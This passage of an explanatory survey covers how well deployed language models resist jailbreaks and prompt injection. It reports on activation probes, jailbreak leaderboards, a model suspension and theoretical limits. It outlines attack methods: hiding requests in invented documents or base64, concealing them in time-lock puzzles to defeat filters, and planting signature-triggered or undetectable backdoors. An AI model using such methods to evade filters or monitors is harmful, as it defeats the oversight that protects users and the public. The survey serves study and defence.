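
If we ignore the compute used by the probe, the earlier formula for compute gives $0.055 \times 3 = 0.165$, about an eighth of the 1.3 for the version without a probe. This matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system would add roughly 1% to the compute used by Claude Opus 4.

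The system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month of production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. People attacked the system for about 1,700 hours, making about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Cost (first generation = 100) | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
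| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as a drop of 87%. But the rebuilt first-generation system refused only 0.073% of queries, and the two versions between it and the final system refused fewer than the final system does, so we can't attribute the fall to the probe. The probe's clearest benefit is that it reduces the computation needed.

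### What can one vulnerability in 198,000 queries establish?

The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but the counts are too small to show that it is the most secure. If people had found vulnerabilities in it at the same rate as in the first-generation system, the expected number in 198,000 queries would have been 3.7. The chance of finding at most one would then have been

$$e^{-3.7}(1 + 3.7) \approx 0.12$$

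so luck could easily explain the difference. The comparison with the two-stage system is weaker still. At that system's rate, the expected number is 1.7, and people would find at most one nearly half the time.

The evidence for judging prompts and replies together is better, because three of the systems do it. Together, these systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the first generation's rate. If the true rates were equal, there would be a 4% to 5% chance of a gap at least this large in their favour.

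Even these calculations are too generous, because they treat queries as independent. One person may send thousands of queries while refining a single idea, and a few skilled people can account for most of the successes. Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the questions and changed the rewards before they tested the two-stage system, and the classifiers guarded different Claude models.

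The number of hours is in some ways more informative than the rate. It shows that a group of motivated people did not quickly find a universal jailbreak, which matters if the likely attacker is an amateur with a few days to spare. It doesn't show that none exists. The outside experts succeeded against the two-stage system, which the paid participants had failed to do with more than half a million queries.

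Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool because tricking a model's final output is easier than manipulating its internal representations. None of these tests examines that claim separately. Attackers can also target probes directly, and in their earlier study Cunningham and colleagues warned that probes might then do worse than separate classifiers, partly because probes are built into the model being attacked.

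### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

A second company independently reached a similar design. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These are hard to filter because a request to find a security hole may come from an attacker or from a programmer who wants to fix it. The probes read one middle layer rather than every layer, and they judge only the user's side of the conversation.

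The main difficulty was prompt length. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so an attacker can put a short harmful request next to an enormous amount of harmless code. If 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and the other 899,900 tokens score -2 each, the average is -1.999, compared with -2 without the harmful request. A linear probe that averaged scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the long attacks.

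Using only the highest-scoring tokens causes false positives on very long prompts, because they contain many tokens that could score highly by chance. One probe that did this caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages over short windows and then takes the highest average. It first passes the activations through a small network, which produces a score $v_j$ and an importance weight $\alpha_j$ for each token. For windows of ten tokens, the result is

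$$\max_t\; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

The probe combines ten sets of such scores and weights. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, although its training data contained only short ones. Training it on long prompts as well would have cost 22 times as much. An automated search, in which a language model rewrote the probe's code about 2,500 times, also produced designs that rely on the highest scores.

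As an alternative to the probe, the researchers prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the same requests, at more than 10,000 times the cost.

| Type of prompt | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Long attacks missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
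| Harmless long prompts flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |

On an overall error score that gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, the probe scored 2.6% and Flash 2.0%. When the probe classified the clear cases and Flash classified the uncertain 8%, the combination did better than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that a probe and a separate model work well together.

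Kramár and colleagues are more cautious than Anthropic about security, and say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Their figure for attacks rewritten as stories shows how much a change of form can still hide a request. Their results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because Anthropic's concern different harms and come from people attacking a complete system. Google nevertheless used Kramár and colleagues' findings to deploy probes for cyber misuse in production.

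Other models now have similar safeguards. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues reported that Anthropic introduced probes for cyber misuse with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. OpenAI added activation classifiers to two of its three GPT-5.6 models, and these can stop an unsafe answer partway through, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The cyber safeguards on the larger of the two, Sol, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, but they cause harmless users some inconvenience. That figure covers all of Sol's cyber safeguards, so the activation classifiers may account for only part of it.

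As with other add-on safeguards, anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the probe out.

### Does a working probe mean that anyone understands the model?

Anthropic says its probes build on its interpretability research, and in one sense they are a success for the field. Amodei hoped that looking inside models would help developers block jailbreaks systematically, and companies now use internal signals for this purpose on real traffic.

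But a probe predicts harm without explaining how the model produces it. It is trained on labelled examples, and nobody has to know what the activations represent. It might detect a plan to answer a dangerous question, or only a topic and writing style that often accompany such a plan. Arditi and colleagues showed that the refusal direction affects what a model does, but a filter can use any signal that reliably accompanies harm, even if that signal doesn't affect what the model does.

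Much of the benefit seems to come from reusing the model's computation, whether or not anyone can interpret it. In their earlier study, Cunningham and colleagues also copied the main model's last layer and retrained the copy as a classifier, which shared the model's earlier layers. Although the retrained layer is no easier to understand than the original, this classifier performed slightly better than a separate one a quarter of the main model's size, and much better than the linear probes.

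The success of probes is therefore better evidence for reading activations than for reverse engineering. A probe for harm detects the kind of broad pattern that Hendrycks and Hiscott preferred to detailed explanations. Neel Nanda co-wrote the work on Gemini, which also fits his team's shift to practical problems in 2025.

Reverse engineering could still help with the cases that probes get wrong. The Gemini probe missed more than 40% of the attacks rewritten as stories, and its score doesn't show why. If researchers could work out which features the probe relies on and how a story changes them, they might predict which other disguises would work before an attacker tried them. For now, developers find these failures mainly by collecting more attacks.

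## How hard are today's deployed models to break?

How hard a deployed model is to jailbreak depends heavily on which company built it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), conducted for FAR.AI, tested the flagship models of four companies with the same attacks and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of the models and none for the other two.

### Fifteen hundred attacks on each model

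The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Some embed the harmful request, for example as a gap to fill in an invented document. Others disguise the text, add a false claim of authority or send a scripted follow-up message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester chose.

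They used the companies' ordinary APIs and covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from that domain if it failed on more than half. If an attack also passed a second round, they tested it on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

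| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, expert's attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding a universal attack at random cost $24 for the cyber domain alone. This figure assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so it is more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would actually spend.

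The zeros are weaker evidence of robustness than they look. By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or about 300,000 of the 100 million combinations. Timm and colleagues also left out all attacks that adapt to the target's replies, because they were too expensive to run at this scale. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attacks broke all 12 defences.

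The automated graders probably also missed some universal jailbreaks. When the researchers checked the graders against human labels, they found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the successful replies. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the threshold:

$$0.98 \times (1 - 0.236) \approx 0.75$$

In biology the graders missed about a third of successful attacks. If those misses were spread evenly, even an attack that always worked would score only about 67%. They can't have been spread that evenly, because ten of the expert's attacks were universal in biology against the older Grok 4.3. None were universal in biology against Grok 4.5, which suggests that its biology safeguards had improved but is poor evidence that they are strong.

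Timm and colleagues attribute the best results to layered defences, which Anthropic and OpenAI had been improving for more than a year. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers could not switch off one layer at a time to measure its effect. They also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. All four companies have since released newer models, so the ranking only covers the models as they were in July 2026.

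### Why government testers broke a model that FAR.AI could not

In every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks for cyber attacks, sometimes within hours, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, which summarises OpenAI's system card. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used tools to find and exploit software flaws, and they did not appear to make it less capable. OpenAI says it reproduced the specific attacks AISI reported and put mitigations in place. The public account is OpenAI's, since AISI lists no post about these jailbreaks on its blog.

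Both results can be right, because a model that resists 1,500 attacks can still be broken by another. AISI's testers could also revise an attack when it failed, while FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance. According to Penligent, AISI had extensive grey-box access, meaning its testers had more information about the system, or control over it, than a customer would.

Timm and colleagues scored written answers to 72 requests per domain, while AISI examined whether a jailbreak lasted through a long cyber task. FAR.AI tested the released product, after OpenAI had introduced mitigations in response to AISI's reports.

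Tests of GPT-5.5 had already produced the same pair of results. AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak for it in six hours, as The Decoder reported, and AISI could not verify OpenAI's final fix. FAR.AI's fixed attacks later found no universal jailbreak for the model. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It is one of the adaptive attacks FAR.AI left out.

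FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, acknowledged a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol within a week of the leaderboard's launch, in an essay he co-wrote about how researchers report such findings (Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*). They argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

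Strong safeguards make attacks slower. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI had broken every leading system it tested, but that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a developer's best-defended domain is a poor guide to how well its other domains are defended. A model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks. Davies concludes that the improvement comes from engineering work, and that developers can't expect greater intelligence alone to produce it.

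Some of that work is now automated. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, searching for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. FAR.AI's results are the better guide to what an amateur using public techniques could do in July, while AISI's better show what a skilled team could do with time to adapt.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a jailbreak led the US government to restrict access to a commercial model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon then prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

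After learning of Amazon's report, the government imposed export controls on both models on June 12. Tom's Hardware reported that the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff, from using them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic complied but disagreed with the decision. It called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's later tests of other models on the same problems. Weaker models such as GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 also found the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

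The government cited national security, and it had some reason to act quickly. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public. Three days after release, officials learned that someone had got past the safeguards, and it takes time to find out how much more such a method can get the model to do.

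Anthropic's comparison shows that the reported outputs gave an attacker very little. It is weaker evidence that the method could not have unlocked something worse, and Anthropic is a party to the dispute. Anthropic says that the method exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, and that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

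The form of the order is harder to defend than the concern behind it. A jailbreak works equally well for citizens and foreigners, so a rule based on nationality would have left many potential attackers with access. In practice, the order took the model away from every user, including people defending their own systems.

The argument over severity is partly about what the safeguards were supposed to stop. Anthropic divides cyber requests into four groups:

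| Group | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other available models can't easily find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging | Allow |

Anthropic deliberately blocks many low-risk requests as a safety margin. A user who gets one of these requests past the classifiers has technically jailbroken the model but gained only routine help. Anthropic puts Amazon's finding in this category. A government looking from outside, however, sees a safeguard that failed to block something it was set up to block.

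Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. On June 26 the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the export controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* also noted. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Programmers still get an answer to a blocked request, but from the weaker Opus 4.8. By Anthropic's own account, the blocked technique produced only routine defensive work, which makes the extra false alarms harder to justify. The 99% figure also applies only to this technique, and attackers can look for others.

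### How bad is a particular jailbreak?

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate the severity of Amazon's finding. Anthropic published a draft scale in July, and in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founders were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released its own draft for jailbreaks that unlock cyber abilities. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3:

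| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Similar to a model with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it throughout | A novice can run it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up |

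The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical.

Capability gain matters most because it sets a minimum and a maximum for the rest of the rating. A jailbreak that is public, easy to use and effective on many tasks still adds little danger if attackers can already do the same things with other tools. Without this rule, a well-known jailbreak that adds little capability could be rated above a secret one that gives criminals expert help.

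A rating can also change while the model stays the same, because it depends on a comparison with existing tools. Anthropic illustrated this for its own scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw would have scored highly before anyone else could find it, but would score zero for capability gain today because every scanner detects it.

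If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would also have scored zero for capability gain, and the other three scores would hardly have mattered. But Anthropic had to test many other models to show this, and a government deciding what to do on the first day would not have had the results. The framework gives the two sides a common question, but they can't settle it until someone has done the testing.

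The Forum leaves jailbreaks rated zero to a company's ordinary policies, so a zero doesn't mean that developers should ignore them. According to Kumari in *Explained*, the Forum plans to test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until December 21, 2026. It advises against relying on the ratings before then.

### Current agents and hidden instructions

The newest models differ even more in how well they resist prompt injection. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that compares models on 17 benchmarks, including one for instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. These are some of the results, as given in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*:

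| Model | How often an attack succeeded within 15 tries |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open weights) | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (open weights) | 94.3% |

Anthropic's models came close behind the two Gemini models. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had been one of the two easiest models to jailbreak in July, so one test or one generation of models is not enough to judge a company by.

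The number of tries makes a large difference to such figures. In an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, very strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate within 100 attempts would have been

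$$1 - (1 - 0.047)^{100} \approx 99\%$$

The real rate was much lower, so some situations must be far harder to attack than others. An agent can be fairly safe on most tasks and still fail reliably on a few. Likewise, we can't predict from the 2.3% for Gemini 4 what would happen after 1,000 attempts, which an attacker could make by putting the same text on many web pages.

Gray Swan also evaluates models privately for AI companies, which gives it a possible conflict of interest. It says it pays for the public tests itself and keeps full editorial control. It developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's Nemotron model has the worst result in the table, so there is no sign that the partnership improved its score.

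Independent tests are especially useful for prompt injection because companies publish such different evidence. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents. Anthropic had reported results for Opus 4.8 from an outside benchmark, an attack tool and 129 of its own browser environments, while OpenAI had used an internal test of connected services for GPT-5.5. A difference between two companies' percentages may therefore reflect their tests more than their models.

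Attackers are improving too. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, warns that they now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. Ye and colleagues measured a similar confusion inside models about where text comes from. The tracker also shows that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained attack, so persistence still helps in direct attacks on the newest models.

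### What changes when anyone can download the weights

All the models in FAR.AI's comparison run on their developers' or partners' servers, where the company can filter every request. An attacker with a private copy of an open-weight model faces no such filters and can retrain it to stop refusing. Davies reported in 2025 that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

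Protection that survives downloading has to be in the weights. The most direct approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of protein models selectively removed the intended abilities, but the effect did not necessarily last after fine-tuning.

Removing knowledge after training has a similar weakness. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), which summarises an update to the International AI Safety Report, notes that a little more training can often undo current methods. An attacker would still need suitable data and some skill, so these methods add an obstacle that filters would not. But the developer can't strengthen that obstacle later, because it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

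By contrast, a company that uses an open-weight model for its own customers has good reason to keep filters in place and can add its own, including probes that read the model's activations. The Nemotron and Kimi results are mainly a warning to these companies. Kolter says anyone hosting a model themselves should want to know how well it behaves by default.

How much a closed model's safeguards limit deliberate misuse depends on what open models can do. In 2026 AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays this short, even a perfect safeguard on a closed model would keep a given cyber ability from attackers for less than a year, unless developers of open models withhold that ability. Under the Frontier Model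 Forum's draft, a jailbreak of a closed model would score zero for capability gain if it unlocked an ability that attackers could already get from an open model.

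## Can anything be proved about hidden faults or about every possible attack?

Researchers have proved that certain defences can't stop every attack, though some of these proofs concern models that nobody would deliberately build. They have also proved a few safety guarantees for small changes to a prompt or for very small networks. Proofs are worth pursuing because, unlike testing, they can cover inputs that nobody has tried.

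### How a prompt can bring out bad behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one that behaves well ($P_+$) and one that behaves badly ($P_-$):

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

The number $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad source before anybody has typed anything. A prompt changes the weights, because text that the bad source is more likely to write counts as evidence that the bad source is writing. After a prompt $s$, the odds are

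$$\frac{\text{weight of bad source}}{\text{weight of good source}} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Suppose the bad source starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000, and every sentence of the prompt is twice as likely under the bad source as under the good one. Each sentence then doubles the odds:

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the bad source |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
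| 10 | 50.6% |
| 15 | 97.0% |
| 20 | 99.9% |

If the bad source started at 1 in a million instead, it would become more likely than not after 20 sentences, so an attacker needs only ten more sentences against a model that starts out a thousand times safer.

The theorem generalises this example. Let $\beta$ be the least amount by which a sentence from the bad source favours that source on average, measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Some prompt of

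$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences will then make the model behave almost as badly as the bad source. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from -1 to 1, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining gap in the average score. In the example $\beta$ is $\log 2$, so a gap of 0.1 takes 16 sentences.

Common safeguards force an attacker to write a longer prompt but don't prevent the attack. A protective system prompt increases the required length roughly in proportion to its own length. Sampling $n$ replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds only $\log n / \beta$ sentences, or ten in the example if $n$ is 1,000. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) found that a method based on choosing the best of several replies comes close to the best possible trade-off between reward and drift from the original model. Even alignment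 that is nearly optimal on average may therefore give little protection against a longer prompt.

### Do real models meet the assumptions?

Anyone can mathematically split a model's output into two sources, but the theorem also requires that the bad source behave badly after every prompt, and that its text remain distinguishable from the good source's however long the prompt gets. A model that wrote a bad sentence at random once in 1,000, whatever came before, would not meet these conditions, and no prompt could make its bad sentences more common. So a small chance of bad behaviour does not by itself make a model vulnerable.

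Wolf and colleagues looked for this pattern in the chat version of Llama 2 13B. Nobody can extract a bad source from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used it to write the prompts. They fitted a curve and estimated the crossover at about three sentences, close to where the original model's behaviour changed. A protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

Across their experiments, the estimated starting weight of the bad source was between about 1 in 66 million and 1 in 10 trillion. A few sentences were still enough because each one favoured the bad source so strongly. The estimate of $\beta$ was five times higher for the aligned model than for the pretrained one. The researchers therefore conjecture that alignment training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

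These experiments support the mechanism, but they used a fine-tuned copy as a stand-in for the bad source. The behaviours they tested, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, are also far milder than help with weapons. Many-shot jailbreaking works better as the number of invented exchanges grows, which is consistent with the theory but also with other explanations.

The theorem covers a model with fixed weights that answers without outside help. A separate filter could still block the prompt or the reply.

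### Messages that a filter can't read

Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that some models have no efficient prompt filter. Their main theorem covers filters that run much faster than the model, have no access to its internals and must let ordinary prompts through.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. In the best-known version, the solver has to square a number $x$ repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by $N$, a product of two large primes:

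$$x^{2^t} \bmod N$$

If $t$ is a million, the solver must do a million squarings, and extra computers don't help because each squaring uses the previous result. The person who made the puzzle knows the two primes, so they can get the answer in a few thousand steps.

The attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the wording of an innocent prompt. To do this, the attacker has a language model write the prompt, using the puzzle's digits in place of the random numbers that normally select its words. Since the digits look random, the result reads like any other prompt. The target model recovers the digits, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that runs faster than the target model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

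Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this target model is contrived. However, real attacks exploit a milder version of the same gap. For example, an attacker can write a request in base64, which the model can read but a weaker filter can't.

If harmful replies are easy to recognise, this proof does not apply to a filter that checks the reply. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem for cases where harm is hard to judge, such as a long business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. In these cases, even a filter that runs for longer than the model can fail.

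They conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that black-box access is not enough. That conclusion is broader than the theorems, which show only that filtering fails for some models. A developer who trained the model and can inspect it is in a better position than the filter in the main proof. That proof doesn't cover the probes that Anthropic and Google use, because they read the model's internals, but this doesn't guarantee that the probes work.

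### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Full access to a network is not always enough either. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor and sells the bank's customers a way to get their loans approved by changing a few digits of the requested amount.

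One construction triggers the backdoor with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The classifier behaves normally unless the small details of an application contain a valid signature, in which case it reverses its decision. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored and clean versions differ. The researchers also show how to make such a backdoor survive further training.

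This protects the backdoor only from black-box tests, so somebody who inspected the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. For two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the company can also hide a backdoor from every efficient test, even one that uses all the weights and training data. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. No efficient test can then distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one, so no efficient interpretability method could find the backdoor.

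The result also limits proofs of robustness. Suppose a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers but allowed a backdoor of this kind. A dishonest trainer could then supply a classifier that looks identical to a robust one but has an adversarial example near every input, so no efficient test of the finished classifier could certify that it is robust.

These results don't show that ordinary training creates such faults. The proofs assume a dishonest trainer with a secret key, and the strongest ones apply to networks much simpler than a transformer. A customer could also demand proof that the company ran the training correctly with honest random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this possible in principle but expensive, and harder when the company also supplies the expertise.

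### Did AI refute the assumptions in 2026?

The proofs of the theorems about filters and backdoors assume that certain mathematical problems are hard. If one of those problems turned out to be easy, the proofs that depend on it would fail, but that alone would not provide a working filter or test.

| Result | What has to be hard |
|---|---|
| No prompt filter much faster than the model | Solving time-lock puzzles quickly |
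| No efficient prompt filter, when attacker and model share a secret | Inverting one-way functions |
| No efficient prompt filter, when the model has a public key | Breaking public-key encryption |
| Backdoor hidden from black-box tests | Forging digital signatures |
| Backdoor hidden from all efficient tests, random Fourier features | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) |
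| Backdoor hidden from all efficient tests, one-hidden-layer network | Finding a planted group of mutually connected points in a random network |

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the assumption that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the proof-checking program Lean confirmed a slightly weaker version of OpenAI's result, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. None of the results in the table relies on the hypothesis. The new algorithm is faster than exponential but not polynomial, and theorists count only polynomial algorithms as efficient. An algorithm that took $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps would be far faster than one that took $2^n$, but would still need about $10^{30}$ steps when $n$ is 10,000.

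AI research on cryptography bears more directly on these assumptions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. The signature backdoor can use any other signature scheme that remains secure.

At the end of November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for problems about structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption faster. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the method beats older ones only at sizes far larger than those in use. Anthropic's other papers increased its confidence in unstructured lattices, which the random Fourier features backdoor uses.

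Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reports that on December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI said they had found weaknesses in cryptographic protocols and were consulting the US government about what to disclose. Because the findings may not all be public, outsiders can't rule out that these weaknesses affect some of the assumptions above.

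### Guarantees against small changes to a prompt

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can beat it. In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed one for language models, called erase-and-check. To protect against strings of up to 20 tokens added to the end of a request, a filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. If an attacker added such a string, one of these versions is the original request. If the filter flags that request, the method flags the attack too, whatever the string contains.

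With Llama 2 as the filter, the method was guaranteed to detect more than 90% of harmful test prompts with added strings of up to 20 tokens. Zou and colleagues' optimised strings were of this length.

The cost rises steeply when the attacker can put tokens elsewhere. For a prompt that is 120 tokens long in total:

| Where the attacker may add up to 20 tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
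| In one block anywhere | 2,211 |
| Scattered anywhere | about $4 \times 10^{22}$ |

More checks also mean more false alarms. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its mistakes were independent, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure should be lower because the versions are so similar.

The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the request as a story, which changes nearly every word. Goldwasser and colleagues found the same limit in a defence that adds random noise to the input to disrupt backdoors. The defence works only if the defender knows how large a change the backdoor needs, and a dishonest trainer who expects the noise can design a backdoor that withstands it.

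### Proofs that use a network's mechanism

Interpretability offers another way to prove things about a model. Researchers who know how a network computes its answers may be able to prove that it performs well without running every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no feed-forward block. The task was to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

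The networks had learned a simple method, in which the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to. The researchers proved minimum accuracies over all 16.8 million inputs, using a different amount of this knowledge in each proof. The networks' true accuracy averaged 99.92%.

| Kind of proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
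|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Treat the network's separate paths one by one | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the mechanism in more detail | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for tighter estimates | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

Knowing how the network was organised reduced the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about 4 million, while lowering the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Reducing the computation by another factor of 16 weakened the guarantee considerably. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee was stronger when the researchers' explanation matched the network more closely.

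Running every input is infeasible for a chatbot, since GPT-3's vocabulary allows about $10^{47}$ prompts of just ten tokens. A shorter proof has to simplify the network and assume that whatever it leaves out causes the largest possible error. In practice these errors mostly cancel, but a proof can't rely on that without an explanation of why they do. If the worst-case error grew by 10% per layer, it would grow about 7,000-fold over the 93 layers of Kimi K3. Even in the one-layer networks, approximating each matrix separately gave an error bound orders of magnitude above the real error, which was too loose to give a useful guarantee.

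A proof also needs an exact definition of success. Such a definition exists for finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has written one for giving a harmless answer.

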